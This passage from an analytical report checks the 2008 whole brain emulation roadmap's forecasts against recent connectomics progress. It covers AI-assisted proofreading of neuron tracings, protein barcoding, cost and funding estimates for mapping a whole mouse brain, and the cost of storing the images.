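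Januszewski and Rieger then improved PATHFINDER with artificial training data. They trained a model called MoGen on 1,795 axons that people had checked, and used it to generate millions of fragments that experts couldn't tell from real ones. Adding these to PATHFINDER's training data cut its errors on unseen mouse axons by another 4.4 per cent. They estimated that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain.

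If labour falls in proportion to errors, 157 years is 4.4 per cent of a total of about 3,600 person-years, or roughly six minutes for each of 70 million neurons. This seems optimistic, because an 84-fold improvement on the MICrONS range would give 5 to 71 minutes per axon, and axons in a whole brain are longer than those that end at the edge of a block. Januszewski and Rieger still call human checking the most time-consuming step.

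Other groups are trying to automate the checking. NEURD, which looks for implausible shapes and connections, made more than 164,000 edits to the MICrONS map. General-purpose AI models were less useful at first. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 on fly and mouse data. The models identified types of segment with 52 to 82 per cent accuracy, averaged across the types, but even the best still did worse than experts overall. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) covers 21 models. Without extra training, most of the open models did no better than chance, and many gave the same answer every time. Brief extra training brought open models level with specialist software.

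The strongest result comes from a specialist model. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single network trained on cell shapes and microscope images matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. This is a large step towards removing the labour of proofreading, but some remains. Once a merge is identified, someone or something must still decide where to cut, a problem *ContactCut* (2026) addresses. Accuracy also drops on tissue that differs too much from the training data.

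Another approach marks neurons with protein barcodes before imaging. The research organisation E11 Bio (2024) describes its PRISM method as "self-proofreading". A combination of protein tags fills each neuron. If a trace breaks, software can look for a fragment with the same combination on the other side of the gap. A sudden change of combination along a fibre suggests that the trace has wrongly joined two neurons. Researchers read the tags with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve fine structure.

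Older colour-labelling methods offered a few hundred distinguishable hues. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that PRISM provides over 750 times as much variety, which would mean hundreds of thousands of barcodes. A mouse brain has far more neurons than that, so many would share a barcode, and software would still need position and shape to tell them apart.

### Scoring the tracing claims

The remark about contouring is *too vague to score*. Software could follow short stretches of membrane in 2008, but Sandberg and Bostrom gave no error rate or fibre length, and the same chapter describes tracing as largely manual. The forecast of a synapse detector was *met on time*. Working detectors existed by 2017, and later ones were good enough for maps with hundreds of millions of synapses, though they miss some.

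The claim that mapping a small brain was "entirely feasible" is scored *met late*. The roundworm's 300-neuron map existed before the roadmap, so it can't count as a successful forecast, and the adult fly's map wasn't finished until 2024. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the delay. Dorkenwald and colleagues measure the synapse-rich part of the fly brain at 0.0175 cubic millimetres, which would have taken 17 to 35 million hours to trace at the 2008 rate. (Collins and colleagues gave this same volume for the brain, which is why their figure was so much smaller than Zheng and colleagues'.) FlyWire needed a few hundred times less labour, although it left out many of the twigs that hand tracing would have included.

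Image interpretation is still a bottleneck in late 2026, so the expectation that it would fade is *not met*. It may still come true, because Sandberg and Bostrom were writing about the long run and error rates have recently been falling quickly. They expected the bottleneck to come from a shortage of computing power, but it came from a shortage of people to correct mistakes.

Faster computers were necessary for the progress so far, since nobody could have run these networks over a petabyte of images in 2008, but they weren't the main reason for it. Janelia used flood-filling networks on its part of the fly brain, while FlyWire used an older type of network that needs less computation, but reached similar accuracy with less human labour. Better image alignment, shared editing software and training data also helped. In *ConnectomeBench2*, accuracy rose as the network received more training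 data. Sandberg and Bostrom had the right idea in their passing remark about programs trained on real examples.

### What the images leave out

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the hardest part of interpretation was estimating from images how neurons and synapses behave, rather than tracing them. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, yet they look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. Different mixtures of ion channels can also produce the same electrical activity, so even a recording of a neuron doesn't show which mixture it has.

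Images do contain some of this information. Software can now predict which chemical messenger a fly neuron releases, though Dorkenwald and colleagues consider the predictions accurate overall but unreliable for any single synapse. In H01, software correctly classified about 87 per cent of excitatory synapses and 85 per cent of inhibitory ones. Researchers have also used the FlyWire map to simulate the fly's brain and predict how neurons respond to taste. These simulations assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, which is crude because an inhibitory synapse in a fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

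FlyWire's map omits electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, because its images are too coarse to show them. MICrONS has recordings of about 76,000 neurons in the living mouse, and experts have matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to those recordings by hand. The matched recordings are valuable for testing models, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that several different models often fit passive recordings equally well. They recommend stimulating or silencing chosen neurons and observing what changes.

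Most connectomes also lack information about receptors, ion channels and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Electron microscopy captures very little of this information. Expansion microscopy can preserve molecular labels, so the same tissue could in principle carry both barcodes for tracing and markers for receptors. Nobody yet knows which of these molecules an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding out in worms, larval zebrafish and flies before attempting a mouse.

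## What a whole mouse connectome would cost

The next big target is a whole mouse brain, and several groups have estimated what mapping it would cost. The roadmap gave no price for comparison, but the estimates can show whether the money would go into "large-scale automated scanning/processing facilities", as the roadmap expected.

### Wellcome's budget

Most later estimates start from Wellcome's 2023 plan. Wellcome estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and calls it the step that needs the most time and money. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the plan's dollar figures for imaging and proofreading. Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) adds the cost of aligning and segmenting the images. The last column shows each cost divided by the mouse's 70 million neurons.

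| Step | Time | Cost | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | About 5 years | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | $800 million | $11 |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |
| Total | Up to 17 years | About $8–22 billion | About $115–315 |

Proofreading accounts for 86 to 95 per cent of the total. Payne's figure of "more than 95%" holds only at the top of the range. Asimov Press's *Barcoding Brains* rounds the plan to 15 years and $10 billion, which is near the bottom of the range.

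At 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 person-years of proofreading is 200 million hours, or just under three hours per neuron. FlyWire needed about a sixth of that time for each fly neuron. To finish in 7 to 15 years, a project would need 7,000 to 14,000 full-time proofreaders, at $70,000 to $210,000 each per year.

Three hours may be too low, since a single MICrONS axon takes 7 to 100 hours to proofread. Even at seven hours per neuron, a mouse brain would need 245,000 person-years. But the online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that reviewers spent a little over 3.5 hours per neuron on H01, which is close to Wellcome's figure and far below the 17 hours that FlyWire's pace would imply for an H01 cell.

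### Microscope time

The roadmap's forecasts imply a much smaller imaging job than the one Wellcome planned:

- Roadmap: 3.5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ 10⁹ voxels a second ≈ 11 machine-years
- Wellcome: 20 microscopes × 5 years = 100 machine-years

Finer voxels explain only a small part of this ninefold gap. Wellcome expected about 500 petabytes of images, which at one byte per voxel is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, or 1.4 times the roadmap's number. The rest, a factor of about six, comes from slower microscopes. Each of Wellcome's would average about 160 million voxels a second, against the roadmap's billion. That is still three times the H01 microscope's average speed, so Wellcome was already assuming faster microscopes.

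The microscopes themselves are fairly cheap. Collins and colleagues calculated how long $100 million worth of them would take to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres:

- 25 multi-beam microscopes like the one used for H01 would take 17.5 years.
- 400 modified transmission microscopes, of the kind very probably used for MICrONS, would take 3.75 years.
- 200 of Princeton's newer transmission microscopes would take 0.69 years.

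The Princeton figure appears to assume that the microscopes never stop. If they ran 65 per cent of the time, as the Princeton group itself assumed, they would need about a year. A five-year project would therefore need about 40 microscopes, costing $20 million. Two tape-collecting slicers could keep up, since one would take 8.6 years to cut the whole brain. These sums leave out staff, buildings and repairs, which probably explains much of the difference from Wellcome's $200–300 million.

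### The falling cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron, in 2025 dollars, fell from $16,500 for the original roundworm connectome to about $100 for recent projects on larval zebrafish. These rough figures cover every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading, though the zebrafish teams hadn't finished proofreading. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost $7 billion.

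A short companion to their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a mouse connectome down to $70 million. It also lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, and its chart marks $1 billion, or $14 per neuron, as the budget threshold for a mouse.

The projection requires costs to fall another hundredfold in about five years, after a 165-fold fall that took about four decades. Neurons are also a poor unit for comparing costs across species. A mouse neuron accounts for 10 to 50 times as much brain tissue as a fly neuron, depending on the estimate of the fly brain's volume, so it costs more to image, and its longer axon takes more work to check. A low price for a small animal is therefore weak evidence of a low price for a mouse. The companion is also partly an appeal for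 money, and it lists projects for funders from $100,000 to over $10 billion.

### Expansion microscopy as a cheaper route

The lowest estimates rely on expansion microscopy, because it replaces electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes and can make protein barcodes visible. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an ordinary light microscope can image about 1.3 cubic millimetres of tissue a year, measured before expansion. The multi-beam electron microscope used for H01 was about as fast, but it cost about $4 million, compared with a few hundred thousand dollars for the light microscope.

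At that speed, one microscope would take about 340 years to image a mouse brain. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue at a time, record voxels 56 times faster and cost $175,000 to $250,000. If they worked equally well on highly expanded tissue, six of them could image a mouse brain in a year. So far they have reached that speed only at resolutions too low for tracing every neuron.

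Payne claims that E11 Bio's PRISM method can make a mouse connectome at least a hundred times cheaper within five years, which would mean $80–220 million. The savings come from three places:

- Light microscopes would cut the cost of imaging to a tenth.
- More efficient software would cut the cost of segmentation by a factor of 10 to 100.
- Barcodes would remove most of the proofreading.

Almost all of the claimed hundredfold saving would come from using barcodes to make proofreading cheaper. Proofreading costs $7–21 billion, while the savings on imaging and segmentation come to about $1 billion. Cutting the total cost a hundredfold requires proofreading to become more than a hundred times cheaper. It also requires the savings on imaging and segmentation, because without them the project would still cost $1.1 billion even if proofreading were free.

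When Payne made the claim in December 2024, E11 Bio had tested PRISM on part of a mouse hippocampus. It planned to increase the imaged volume and the variety of barcodes about tenfold every year. Five years of that growth would multiply the volume by 100,000, enough to go from about 0.004 cubic millimetres to a whole mouse brain. Payne acknowledged that the software still needed a lot of work before it could remove the proofreading bottleneck. E11 Bio develops PRISM and was looking for partners, so it has an interest in a low estimate.

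Schons, a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, estimates that a whole mouse connectome would cost $100 million and take five years using expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER. Schons credits PATHFINDER with proofreading 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would need about 3,300 person-years, close to the 3,600 or so implied by the Google team's later estimate. At Wellcome's labour costs, 3,300 person-years would cost $230–690 million, well over Schons's budget for the whole project. The $100 million estimate therefore holds only if barcodes or better software remove most of the checking that remains after PATHFINDER.

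Collins and colleagues are more cautious. They consider electron microscopy the most reliable route in the near term, but expect a fast expansion-based system fairly soon. Their calculations for expansion microscopy are speculative. Researchers have traced every neuron in a small sample of mouse cortex after 16-fold expansion, but most of the calculations assume 24-fold expansion and use microscope speeds from separate studies.

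Expanding a mouse brain of half a millilitre by a factor of 24 in every direction would produce about seven litres of gel. A lab would have to cut the gel, or the brain before expansion, without losing the fine fibres at the cuts. The gel can also tear, or warp over long distances. Barcodes may also increase imaging time. If a microscope can read four to six labels in each pass, E11 Bio's 18 protein tags would need three to five passes.

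Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers have achieved fast imaging of whole mouse brains, tracing at about 20-nanometre resolution, and barcoding separately, but still have to combine them. The low estimates also share people and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Collins and colleagues include Todd Huffman of E11 Bio and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes whole brain emulation, and Schons relies on E11 Bio's barcodes.

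Electron microscopy could become much cheaper too. Collins and colleagues cite RoboEM, a program whose developers estimated that correcting errors by computer cost 400 times less than similarly accurate work by people. Zanichelli and colleagues think the newest software has already cut the cost of proofreading a cubic-millimetre sample to about the cost of imaging it.

If PATHFINDER achieves the 84-fold saving that its developers think possible, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading falls to $80–250 million. If segmentation costs also fall as much as Payne expects, an electron microscope project would cost roughly $300–630 million in total. This is a more plausible target than $100 million because it doesn't require a new way of preparing an entire brain, but it still depends on software that nobody has used to finish a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

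### Who is paying

John Ngai, who led the BRAIN Initiative, an American neuroscience programme, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that the technology needed at least five more years before scientists could start building a whole mouse connectome. The foundation's article described a possible central hub with several electron microscopes and powerful computers, much like the facility in the roadmap.

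Funding so far has gone to smaller projects. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, its programme for mapping connections in mammalian brains, with about $150 million over five years. It supports the two projects that each aim to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. This work relies heavily on a single public funder, so a change in priorities can affect it, as seems to have happened to Harvard's project in 2025.

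Other grants are smaller still. In 2024 Wellcome funded the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which had asked for £15.2 million for equipment. The main purchase, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, is Britain's first multi-beam electron microscope. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the fly connectome. Bock wants to make the technology available across biology rather than map one mouse brain.

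Sandberg and Bostrom correctly expected money to be short. They wrote that scanning would depend on research budgets unless it found medical or other uses, and that large investors would probably wait for solid demonstrations and a plausible route to profit. But their closing statement specifically named the cost of automated facilities, whereas in Wellcome's budget imaging and segmentation together make up only 5 to 14 per cent of the total, and the rest pays people to do work that the software can't.

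The funding claim is *not met*, though this could change soon. Nobody has funded even the $200–300 million of imaging, which could count in the roadmap's favour, but funders have little reason to buy images that they can't afford to trace. If proofreading becomes 84 times cheaper and segmentation doesn't, facilities will account for over 80 per cent of the cost and the roadmap's claim will be correct.

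### Storing the images

The roadmap did put a price on data storage. It estimated that electron microscope images of a whole human brain would fill a billion terabytes, and that this much storage would cost $1 million in 2043. By the same estimate, a project with $1 billion to spend could afford it 14.4 years earlier, in 2028.

The forecast's 14.4 years are based on the price of working memory, the fast memory a computer uses while running a program. A budget a thousand times larger buys as much as three tenfold falls in price would, so 14.4 years allows 4.8 years for each fall. That is the roadmap's rate for working memory, and its rate for discs is 3.5 years. Working memory makes sense for running an emulation, but an archive of images should be stored on discs.

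The disc trend was far too optimistic. It implies a 19,000-fold fall in price over 15 years. Collins and colleagues give a price of $11 per terabyte for 2023, so for the trend to hold, a terabyte would have had to cost over $200,000 in 2008. One-terabyte drives sold for a few hundred dollars that year. At the 2023 price, a billion terabytes would cost $11 billion, far above the larger budget.

Compression makes up the difference. Collins and colleagues describe software that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making segmentation much worse. The roadmap's estimate already included some compression, since voxels of 2.5 × 2.5 × 50 nanometres would produce about 4.4 billion terabytes of raw data for a human brain. Compressed 128-fold, the data would take up 34 million terabytes and cost about $380 million to store on discs at the 2023 price. The $1 billion forecast is therefore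 met through compression, several years early, while the $1 million forecast isn't due until 2043.

This verdict, like the roadmap's forecast, covers only the price of the drives. Running a data centre costs far more than buying them. Drives for Wellcome's 500 petabytes of mouse images would cost about $5.5 million, but Payne estimates that keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data, and plans to map only the larger, insulated axons at lower resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested avoiding the storage problem by tracing each batch of images as it arrived and then deleting it. Payne proposes much the same for the mouse, but once the images were deleted, nobody could correct tracing errors found later unless the project had kept the tissue.
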